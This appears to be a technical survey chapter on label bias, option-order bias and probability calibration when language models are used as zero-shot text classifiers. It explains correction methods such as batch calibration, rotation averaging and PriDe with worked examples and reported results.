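Batch calibration estimates bias from the model's average scores on real texts, so it avoids the problem of artificial inputs. But those averages also reflect how common each category is. If the average score for "positive" on a set of reviews is 0.9, the model may be biased, or 90% of the reviews may be positive. There is no way to tell which without labels or outside knowledge. The usual form of batch calibration treats the whole difference from an equal split as bias.

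Suppose that 90% of the reviews are positive and the scores are already right. A third of the reviews have a positive score of 0.8, and 80% of these are positive. The rest score 0.95, and 95% of these are positive. The average positive score is 0.9, so batch calibration divides positive scores by 0.9 and negative scores by 0.1. For a review at 0.8 this gives 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the corrected positive score is 0.89/2.89 = 0.31. Using average log-probabilities instead would give 0.26. The reviews that scored 0.8 are now labelled "negative", although 80% of them are positive, so accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

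The zero-shot results for PaLM 2 fit this pattern. Batch calibration lowered accuracy by two points or more on four of the 13 tasks, all of which have categories of unequal size. The largest drop was on the entailment set CB, from 85.7% to 67.9%. CB has only 56 test texts, so this drop means ten fewer correct answers.

Unequal category sizes sometimes do less harm than this. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests a related batch method on sounds. When the most common category was 20 times as frequent as the rarest, its gain in accuracy shrank from 4.9 to 3.1 points. The damage depends partly on how well the scores separate the categories. If the positive reviews had all scored 0.99 and the negative ones 0.01, a cut-off of 0.9 would give the same labels as a cut-off of 0.5.

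Placeholders and random words only partly avoid this confusion. Contextual calibration estimates the bias from placeholders rather than the real texts, so a skewed sample can't distort the estimate. But it still replaces the model's tendency to favour some labels with an equal split, which is wrong for a skewed sample. Domain-context calibration uses random words from the texts, and these may reflect a real difference in how common the labels are. If most of the medical notes in a collection are about sick patients, some of the model's tendency to predict "sick" is justified, but the method removes it along with the rest.

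Users can correct for this by putting the base rate back. In the example with 90% positive reviews, a user who enters 0.9 as the base rate multiplies by 0.9/0.9 for positive and 0.1/0.1 for negative, so the scores don't change. The base rate has to come from outside the model, for instance from an earlier hand count or official statistics. If it came from the model's own average score, the scores would never change and any bias would remain. A user who knows only a plausible range for the base rate can compute the labels at both ends and have a person check the texts whose label changes, like the review that turned positive at 61%.

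### What "calibration" means in these names

All four methods are "calibration" only in that they reduce bias towards certain labels, so their scores need not match how often the predictions are correct. Suppose half of the messages in a set are spam. A classifier gives half of the messages a spam probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, and it is right 80% of the time in both groups. The average score is 0.5, so batch calibration finds no bias and changes nothing. But the classifier's confidence is 0.99 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.19. Dividing by b moves the scores towards one label or the other, but it can't correct a model that is too confident about both labels.

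The long-label experiment shows this on real data. With five examples in the prompt, normalised contextual calibration raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro F1 from 0.547 with length normalisation alone to 0.635. The ECE barely changed, from 0.135 to 0.133. Contextual calibration without length normalisation had an ECE of 0.635, because it gave high probabilities to labels that were nearly always wrong.

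The final rescaling also affects the scores, though not the choice of label. Zhao and colleagues apply a softmax to the ratios p(y)/b(y), whereas Estienne and colleagues divide each ratio by the sum of the ratios. With two categories and a perfectly neutral placeholder, there is no bias to remove, so a score of 0.99 should remain 0.99. But the ratios are 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a softmax turns them into 0.88 and 0.12. Here the softmax can't give a score above 0.88, however certain the model is. Anyone who intends to use the scores should divide by the sum, and still needs to check them against labelled texts.

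## Does the order of the options change the answer?

Label bias is often a preference for the name of a category. A prompt that lists the categories as "A. spam" and "B. not spam" can add order bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list or the letter attached to it. If a model is biased towards "A", swapping the two lines can change the label of a borderline message. Current models still show order bias, mostly on texts that are hard for them to classify. Order bias is easier to measure than a preference for a name because the user controls the order.

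### Place or symbol

In an ordinary list, the first option is always labelled "A", so a bias toward the first position looks the same as a bias toward the letter. Reordering the category names while keeping the letters in place shows that a model has one of these biases, but not which one, because a category such as "spam" changes position and letter together.

Two other changes separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in the list. The first is to shuffle the letters, so that the list might run "C, A, D, B". Each letter can then appear in every place, so any remaining preference for "A" is due to the letter itself. The second is to remove the letters and ask the model for the option's name, which leaves only the effect of place.

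In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried shuffling the option letters and removing them in zero-shot multiple-choice questions. They grouped the questions by the letter of the right answer, measured the model's accuracy on each group, and computed the standard deviation across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions, it was 5.5 percentage points with the ordinary list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. This suggests that GPT-3.5's bias came mostly from the letters.

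Removing the letters also changed how the answers were obtained, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the letters' effect. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and the open models' answers came from length-normalised scores of the option texts. Without letters, little bias towards particular positions remained in LLaMA 13B, but a good deal remained in LLaMA 30B. In Llama 2 70B, bias grew slightly on two of the three test sets, perhaps because the model's preferences for letters and for positions had been cancelling each other. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy too, so it is more useful for diagnosing the bias than for correcting it. Replacing "A" with "a", "1" or "(A)" made no remarkable difference.

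### The early experiments

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reported some of the largest effects. GPT-4 answered 57% of abstract algebra questions correctly with the options in their original order, 27% with the worst order for each question, and 80% with the best. Across five test sets, the gap between the best and worst orders was 13 to 53 percentage points for GPT-4 and up to 74 points for the older InstructGPT.

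Each gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in one order and wrong in another. The researchers chose the order for each question knowing the right answer, so the gaps do not show what an ordinary user would gain or lose. A model that made a new random guess for each of the 24 possible orders of four options would have a gap of almost 100 points, even if it favoured no position or letter.

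Zheng and colleagues moved the right answer to the same letter in every question. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 60.9% when the right answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. LLaMA 30B's accuracy ranged from 41.2% at D to 68.2% at A. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly.

*Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), the early study closest to everyday classification, had GPT-3.5 classify each text twice, with the numbered list of categories in a different random order each time. The answer changed for 35.7% of texts when the categories were 77 kinds of banking request, 34.1% when they were 20 newsgroups, 69.3% when they were 28 emotions, and 87.9% in TACRED, where the model chooses which of 42 options describes the relation between two people or things. When the answer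 changed, the model tended to choose categories near the top of the list. The categories were always numbered from the top, starting with "Label 1", so either early position or low numbers could explain this.

### What remains in current models

Current models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after reordering may have nothing to do with the order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares eight orders of the options with eight repeats of one order, using 1,700 difficult exam questions with 4 to 32 options.

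For six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reordering the options changed the answers only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did. The share of questions that received more than one answer was 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher across eight orders than across eight repeats. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, changed its answer on 46.3% of the questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 51.1% when the order varied. The decision model Jev was much more sensitive to order. Version 1.13 changed its answer on 15% of the questions across repeats and 41% across orders.

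Average accuracy again hid these changes, varying by less than three points between orders for every one of these models.

Each option kept its symbol when it moved, so a fixed preference for "A" would have favoured the same option in every order. The options' positions, or the unusual sequence of symbols, seem a more likely cause of Jev's changes, though Song and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

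Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten commercial and open models on 200 film reviews. They reversed a five-point scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". The share of answers that changed ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. When the models sampled their answers at random, reversing the scale changed 9.5% to 21% of them, while running the same prompt twice changed 0% to 16%. For six of the ten models, the effect of reversal was clearly larger than the random variation. Some of the effect may not be order bias, because people usually expect a higher number to mean a better review.

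Those prompts contained five worked examples per category. In further tests on Qwen3-8B, removing the examples raised the share of changed answers by about 7 points, so a zero-shot classifier may be less stable. Turning on the model's thinking mode raised accuracy by 3 points, but it also raised the share of changed answers by 9 points. These tests covered only one small model, and Song and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much order affects large models that reason at length.

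No single position is favoured by all models. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found a modest preference for the first of ten positions across 17 models, while *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D. *RBCorr* found fairly even use of the letters A to D. But letter use can stay even when reordering the options changes many answers, because shifts towards "A" on some texts can offset shifts away from it on others.

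Order still affects hard questions the most. Jev's answer changed across the eight orders 28% to 31% of the time on easy questions and 61% to 63% of the time on hard ones. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in 41 open models. Their answers changed mainly when the two leading options had similar probabilities, because a small preference for a position or letter is then enough to decide the answer.

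### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to run the prompt with the options in several orders and combine the scores for each category. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 when "A" means spam and 0.6 when "A" means not spam. The spam score is 0.8 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, so the average is 0.6.

This average doesn't fully remove the preference for "A". Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), make it possible to split the model's answer into two parts. Let e be the evidence for spam and b the preference for "A", which here includes any preference for first place:

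b + e = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

b − e = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Half the difference gives e = 0.49, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.62. Half the sum gives b = 0.90, so with no evidence either way, the model would give "A" a probability of 0.71.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.62 is small, but it grows with the bias. If "A" had received 0.97 and 0.925 instead, the evidence would still amount to 0.62, while averaging the probabilities would give 0.52. Both methods choose the same label when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are more.

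For K options, K rotations are enough, since each rotation moves the last option to the front until every option has been in every place once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove that averaging the logarithms then removes the bias exactly, provided that it simply adds to the evidence. If option i has evidence c(i) and stands in place j in rotation t, its log-probability is

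log p(i, t) = c(i) + b(j) − log Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities in that rotation sum to 1. Over all K rotations, every option collects the same total of b(j) and the same total of log Z(t). These totals cancel in a final softmax, which leaves only the evidence c(i).

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of option order on 11 open models. The table shows averages. They measured the share of changed answers by reversing the list of options. The two-option row covers only eight models, because the other three put too little probability on the option labels.

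| Task | Options | Answers changed, one order | Answers changed, all rotations | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | 20 | 32.8% | 13.8% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 33.4% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| Attempts to hijack a prompt | 2 | 18.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

If the bias were purely additive, reordering the options would not change the answer after averaging over rotations. With two options, this is true for any bias, because the two rotations are the only possible orders. With 20 options, rotation leaves most neighbours in the same sequence, so averaging can't cancel effects that depend on which option comes just before another. On a benchmark with 2 to 6 options per question, averaging made no measurable difference to accuracy.

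Each order requires a separate pass through the model. Trying all 20! orders of 20 options would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ passes per text, and even 20 rotations per text take a lot of compute for a large collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop once the leading option is far enough ahead. On an 18-option task, this took an average of 7.3 rotations per text and gave the same answer as all 18 rotations for 98.7% of the texts. A more cautious threshold, checked on separate texts, took an average of 10.6 rotations.

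When a hosted model returns only text, the user can vote across several orders instead. *GYROval* (2026) describes reordering as the only workable remedy in that case. Voting across eight orders raised accuracy by about one point for Jev and by 0.5 to 5.6 points for the language models in Song and colleagues' tests. For Jev, voting across orders was not clearly more accurate than voting across eight repeats of one order. Even when Jev's answer stayed the same in all eight orders, it was wrong 37% to 38% of the time.

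### Estimating the preference once

If the preference for "A" is about the same for every text, there is no need to reorder the options for all of them. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), measures it on a small sample, typically 5% of the texts. For each sampled text, it runs all K rotations and averages the log-probability of each symbol, whatever category the symbol stands for:

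prior(A) = exp(average of log p(A)) / Σ exp(average of log p(d))

The sum runs over all the symbols d. In the spam example, this gives "A" a prior of 0.71 and "B" a prior of 0.29, as before. PriDe averages these priors over the sample, then divides the scores of each remaining text by the average priors and rescales them, as the corrections for label bias do. If a message scores 0.6 for "A" (spam), the correction lowers that score to 0.38, so the label changes to "not spam". With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe averages 1.15 passes per text, compared with 4 for full rotation.

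With batch calibration, a category that is common in the data can look like one the model favours. PriDe avoids this problem because each letter stands for every category equally often in its rotated sample, so the letters' average scores don't depend on how common spam is. Neither PriDe nor full rotation can remove a preference for the word "spam" itself, because that preference moves with the word from letter to letter.

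Contextual calibration, which estimates the model's preference for certain answer letters from placeholders such as "N/A", is a poor substitute. In *RBCorr*, it lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model by 9.5 to 14 points on four groups of exam questions.

A prior may also need measuring again when the task changes. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, with some loss of accuracy when the subjects were far apart. *RBCorr* reports less encouraging results for a similar correction based on average scores. The correction kept at least 80% of both its bias reduction and its accuracy gain in only 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% of transfers between models or prompts. That is a demanding standard, but estimating a new prior takes little effort.

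### When one correction does not fit every text

PriDe works badly if the preference varies from text to text. Suppose b is 0 on easy messages and 1.8 on hard ones. PriDe then subtracts the average, 0.9, from both. An easy message with a correct spam score of 0.95 drops to 0.89, so its label stays the same but its score is now too low. A hard message with evidence of −0.5, which favours "not spam", starts at 1.3 and drops only to 0.4, so it is still wrongly labelled "spam". Averaging over both orders of the same message would correct both errors.

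Ok and colleagues show why the usual measures of bias can miss this. When every option appears equally often in every place, a text whose answer never changes contributes equally to all the letters. Only texts whose answers change can make the letter counts uneven, so

unevenness of all answers = share of texts that change × unevenness among those texts

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. Suppose two models choose between "A" and "B". One changes its answer on 20% of the texts and answers "A" 75% of the time on those texts. The other changes on only 10% but always answers "A" on them. If both split their remaining answers evenly, each chooses "A" 55% of the time overall. Their unevenness is the same, though the first has twice as many unstable labels.

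The next table compares PriDe with a low-compute form of averaging that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. The figures are averages over open models and tests with at least three options. The letter gap is the difference in accuracy between placing the right answer at the best letter and placing it at the worst.

| Correction | Texts whose answer changes | Letter gap, points | Accuracy, points | Consistently wrong answers, points |
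|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | almost the same | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | about a third fewer | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | about a third fewer | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe removes much of the general bias towards particular letters, but almost as many answers still depend on the order. In the film-review study, Wang and colleagues found that it did not reduce the share of answers that changed when the scale was reversed. Averaging the results from an order and its reverse makes more answers stable, but many of the newly stable answers are wrong. In nine out of ten such cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice before averaging.

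Reversing the options also fails to cancel some preferences. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the letters A and D over B and C.

### One prompt for each option

Another approach shows the model one category at a time and asks whether it fits the text. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) points out that the order can't matter here, because there is no list and no letter. Like P(True), this takes one pass per category, the same number as full rotation. A constant tendency to answer "Yes" raises all the scores but doesn't change their ranking.

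When each option gets its own yes/no prompt, the model can't compare the options. Given a bank customer's message, "I lost my card and can't remember the PIN", it might confidently answer "Yes" for both "lost card" and "forgotten PIN", without being asked which fits better. A category such as "none of the above" makes no sense unless the model can see the others.

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 81.4% accuracy on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a test for decision models, with all the options in one prompt. A system that ran the same model with a separate prompt for each option reached 76.2%. The difference is 12 questions, and the prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that showing the options together improves accuracy.

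Zhang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by putting all the options in one prompt but preventing the model from relating them to one another. Accuracy on their 18-option task fell from 63.3% with rotation to 4.2%, slightly below chance. The model had not been trained on such a layout, which may explain much of the drop. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that a decision model adapted to a parallel layout of the options changed its answer on 0.5% of questions after reordering, compared with 25.8% for the original model.

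Shortlisting the options may take fewer passes while still letting the model compare them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked GPT-4 to rank the options and then showed it only the top two. Its accuracy on five-option common-sense questions was 84.2%, compared with 84.3% when it saw all five, but on chemistry questions its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 65.5%. A user with 20 categories could shortlist two or three in one pass and then average over the orders of those. With a shortlist of two, this would take three passes instead of 20.

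## Are a model's token probabilities calibrated?

Correcting for label bias and order bias can improve a classifier's choice of label, but it can't fix overconfidence across every category, which comes mostly from training. Next-word training pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities, while much of the later training that makes it a chat model pushes it towards a single answer.

### What next-word training rewards

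Pretraining lowers a model's log loss on the next token across a huge collection of text. Suppose "Yes" follows a certain kind of prompt 80% of the time in that text, and "No" follows it the other 20%. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of p and "No" the rest, its average loss is

−0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

Suppose a label is correct 80% of the time. If a model always gives that label a probability of 0.5, its average log loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.93 if the model predicts 0.99, and 0.50 if it predicts 0.8, which is the lowest possible. Log loss is therefore minimized when the predicted probability equals the true frequency.

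But this is only the frequency of "Yes" in the text, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that next-token training doesn't require it to match how often the answer is right. Even so, Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), reported in 2022 that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format.

### Calibration over meanings

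A model can express one answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are calibrated over meanings as well as single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

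Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that calibration errors raise the log loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer on those questions would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

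The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so it is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This part of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. It predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer immediately.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on trivia and maths questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. Nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its sampled answers differ from one another often enough.

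A model can usually sort a text into a few familiar categories in one step, so the theory suggests that a base model's probabilities should be fairly well calibrated. But these tests used open-ended questions and few-shot prompts, and most people classify texts with chat models.

### Why later training sharpens the scores

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and that 80% of messages of a certain kind are spam. If the model answers "spam" with probability p, its expected reward is

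0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p

A calibrated p of 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.68, while p = 1 gives 0.80. The average reward keeps rising with p until the model always outputs "spam". Many training methods limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. Suppose 80% of judges prefer "Yes" to "No" after some prompt. Let D be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", let β be a strength setting that is often 0.1, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The average loss is then

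−0.8 × ln σ(βD) − 0.2 × ln σ(−βD)

This has the same form as the log loss above, with σ(βD) in place of p, so the loss is lowest when σ(βD) is 0.8. But σ(βD) isn't the model's probability of answering "Yes". It reaches 0.8 only when D is ln(4) / 0.1 = 13.9, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about a million. A model that started with a calibrated probability of 0.8 would end above 0.999999. Training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes the probability in this direction.

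The way developers test models adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always scores better on average by guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. The two versions did equally well on average across the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge can't explain the change.

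Both figures are small partly because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95, splits the other 0.05 evenly, and is right 75% of the time. The usual ECE, which counts only the chosen answer, is 0.20, but counting all four options gives 0.10. It is still fair to compare the two versions of GPT-4 with each other, but not to compare either figure with a usual ECE.

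Later results are mostly consistent with this. *DiCal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU after pretraining, but several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in the Mistral 7B family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on example replies uses the same log loss as pretraining.

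Calibration varies a lot between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

### When ECE is just the error rate

A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so comparing a model's ECE with its error rate is a useful test of how informative the size of its scores is. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured zero-shot label probabilities for five open chat models. They also trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways, using the same data each time. The table shows results on AG News, including AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

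| Model | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.185 | 0.179 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.144 | 0.132 | 0.750 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.138 | 0.086 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 4B, more reinforcement learning | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.842 |

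For the Gemma and Qwen models as released, ECE was 92% to 97% of the error rate, which suggests an average confidence of about 0.99. Cook and Song had to fit large temperatures to soften the scores of the newer Gemma 4. GLM-4 was less extreme, and its ECE on three other tasks was 0.016 to 0.037, so not all chat models are this overconfident.

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable. Their training experiment is weak evidence for this, because Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning then lowered its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.135, and DPO lowered it to 0.117. On AG News, ECE fell only because the model made fewer mistakes. ECE stayed almost equal to the error rate, so the model was still nearly certain of every answer.

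In the experiment, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average expected calibration error to 0.034, which shows more clearly that overconfidence can be reversed. But the fine-tuning used examples from the same tasks, so the resulting model was no longer a zero-shot classifier for them.

### Unsure or disputed?

A score of 0.5, even if calibrated, may mean that the model cannot tell whether a message is spam, in which case a better model could. It may also mean that people disagree about the message, such as a newsletter from a charity the recipient once gave money to, and a better model could not settle that disagreement.

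The right score also depends on how the dataset records disagreement. Suppose 60% of people would call each of 100 comments hateful. If the dataset keeps only the majority vote of a large panel, all 100 comments are labeled hateful and the right score is 1. If it keeps the label of one randomly chosen person per comment, about 60 are labeled hateful and the right score is 0.6. A model trained on majority votes therefore learns to be confident about comments that divide people, even with log loss. Anyone who wants scores that reflect the split has to compare them with individual votes.

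*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3 models' label scores with the shares of human votes, using prompts with ten worked examples. On hate speech, where each text gets one label, the sum of absolute differences between the 70-billion-parameter chat model's scores and the vote shares averaged 0.81, out of a maximum of 2. Counting the chosen label as 1 and the others as 0 gave an average of 0.90, so the scores reflected the split of votes only slightly better than the bare labels did.

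The problem is worse when several labels can be valid at once, as when a comment is both angry and sad. A softmax makes the label probabilities sum to 1, so a model that gives "anger" 0.6 can give "sadness" at most 0.4, however sad the comment is. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) explains that, in general, a language model returns one distribution over possible next tokens rather than a separate probability that each continuation is valid.

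Ma and colleagues found that the larger and fine-tuned models gave nearly all their probability to one label, wrote it, and then gave nearly all of it to another, rather than spreading it over the valid labels. On a set of emotional tweets, in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written. The second-highest probability is therefore a poor guide to whether a second label applies.

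The table compares several other ways to get scores from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, using Reddit comments labelled with emotions and with moral concerns. Distance is the sum of absolute differences between the scores and the vote shares, and log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Lower is better for both.

| Source of the scores | Emotions, distance | Emotions, log loss | Moral concerns, distance | Moral concerns, log loss |
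|---|---|---|---|---|
| First label token, each label against "none" | 4.71 | 23.9 | 1.85 | 5.3 |
| Labels the model wrote, counted as 0 or 1 | 1.31 | 24.1 | 1.07 | 19.7 |
| A separate question about each label | 1.32 | 3.6 | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| Highest score at any step of the written list | 1.27 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| BERT trained on labelled comments | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

Asking about each label separately removed most of the confident misses, but the resulting scores were no closer to the votes than the written labels alone. Taking each label's highest score at any step did better on both measures and needed no extra prompts. A small trained model was still much closer to the votes.

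No method could have reached a distance of zero, because each comment had only three or four annotators. If people are evenly split on a comment and three of them vote, the share of votes differs from one half by 0.25 on average. Good evidence about disputed categories requires many votes per text, which these datasets lack.

### Outcomes that no text settles

Some questions can't be answered from the text alone. People of the same age, education and job earn different amounts, so a description of these doesn't determine whether a person earns more than some threshold. The right score is the share of people fitting the description who earn more than the threshold, and it will often be far from both 0 and 1.

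Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models this way. They turned the records of 160,000 people in a 2018 US census survey into lists of ten facts and asked the models whether each person's income was above $50,000. They used zero-shot prompts with lettered answers and averaged the scores over both orders of the options. The table compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate people with incomes above $50,000 from the rest.

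| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier, base | Brier, tuned | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
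| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Most of the models ranked people well. A simple statistical model trained on 1.5 million records had an AUROC of 0.79, and a stronger one reached 0.90. But these two were much better calibrated than any language model in the test, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.03 and 0.00.

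About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000. Predicting a probability of 0.37 for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, and eight of the 17 models scored worse. A user who knew the base rate would have had better probabilities by assigning it to everyone than by using one of those eight models, though not a better ranking.

Instruction tuning raised ECE for six of the eight pairs, but the base models weren't well calibrated either. Their scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B, average confidence was 0.07 below accuracy in the base version and 0.22 above it in the tuned version.

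The base models' results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. But their theory applies to data like the training text, and a census record rewritten as a list with lettered answers may be too unlike that text. The prompts also had no worked examples to show a base model what the letters were for. So we can't assume that a base model will be well calibrated with a zero-shot prompt.

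Cruz and colleagues also varied how much Mixtral 8x7B knew about each person, starting with only place of birth and race. Those two facts say little about income, so the scores should all have stayed fairly close to the base rate. Both versions did become less confident with fewer facts. But across the different amounts of information, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model and 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one. The tuned model kept sorting people towards the extremes whether or not the facts supported it. (Asking tuned models to write a probability as a number usually gave better calibrated scores.)

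A score can also be wrong by different amounts for different groups. With the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, Black respondents received scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents who were equally likely to have a high income. Most of the other models showed smaller gaps, and in some base models Black respondents received the higher scores. A single ECE for the whole population would not reveal these differences.

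A model that predicts one outcome well may predict another badly. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested models on many prediction tasks and found that performance varied widely, even between tasks built from the same dataset. When a model did well on a task overall, its probabilities were also a better guide to which individual predictions were right, so they are least helpful on tasks where the model makes the most errors. The researchers also found measures that need no labelled data and strongly indicate how well a model will do on a new task. These could help a user decide which tasks to avoid, but they don't make the probabilities calibrated.

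### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so this message is spam", the label that follows is almost certain to be "spam", and its token probability mostly measures whether the label matches the reasoning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports a related effect: instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

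The uncertainty may still show up between runs. The model's overall score for a label is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

score(y) = average over reasoning runs r of p(y | text, r)

Suppose seven runs out of ten end in "spam" and give it a probability of 0.99, while the other three end in "not spam" and give "spam" a probability of 0.01. Each run's probability is close to 0 or 1, but the average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70.

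This average isn't necessarily calibrated either. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through maths problems, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right on the easier set, but often only a modest share of the runs gave it. If 60% of runs give an answer that is almost always right, a confidence of 0.6 is much too low. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on competition problems.

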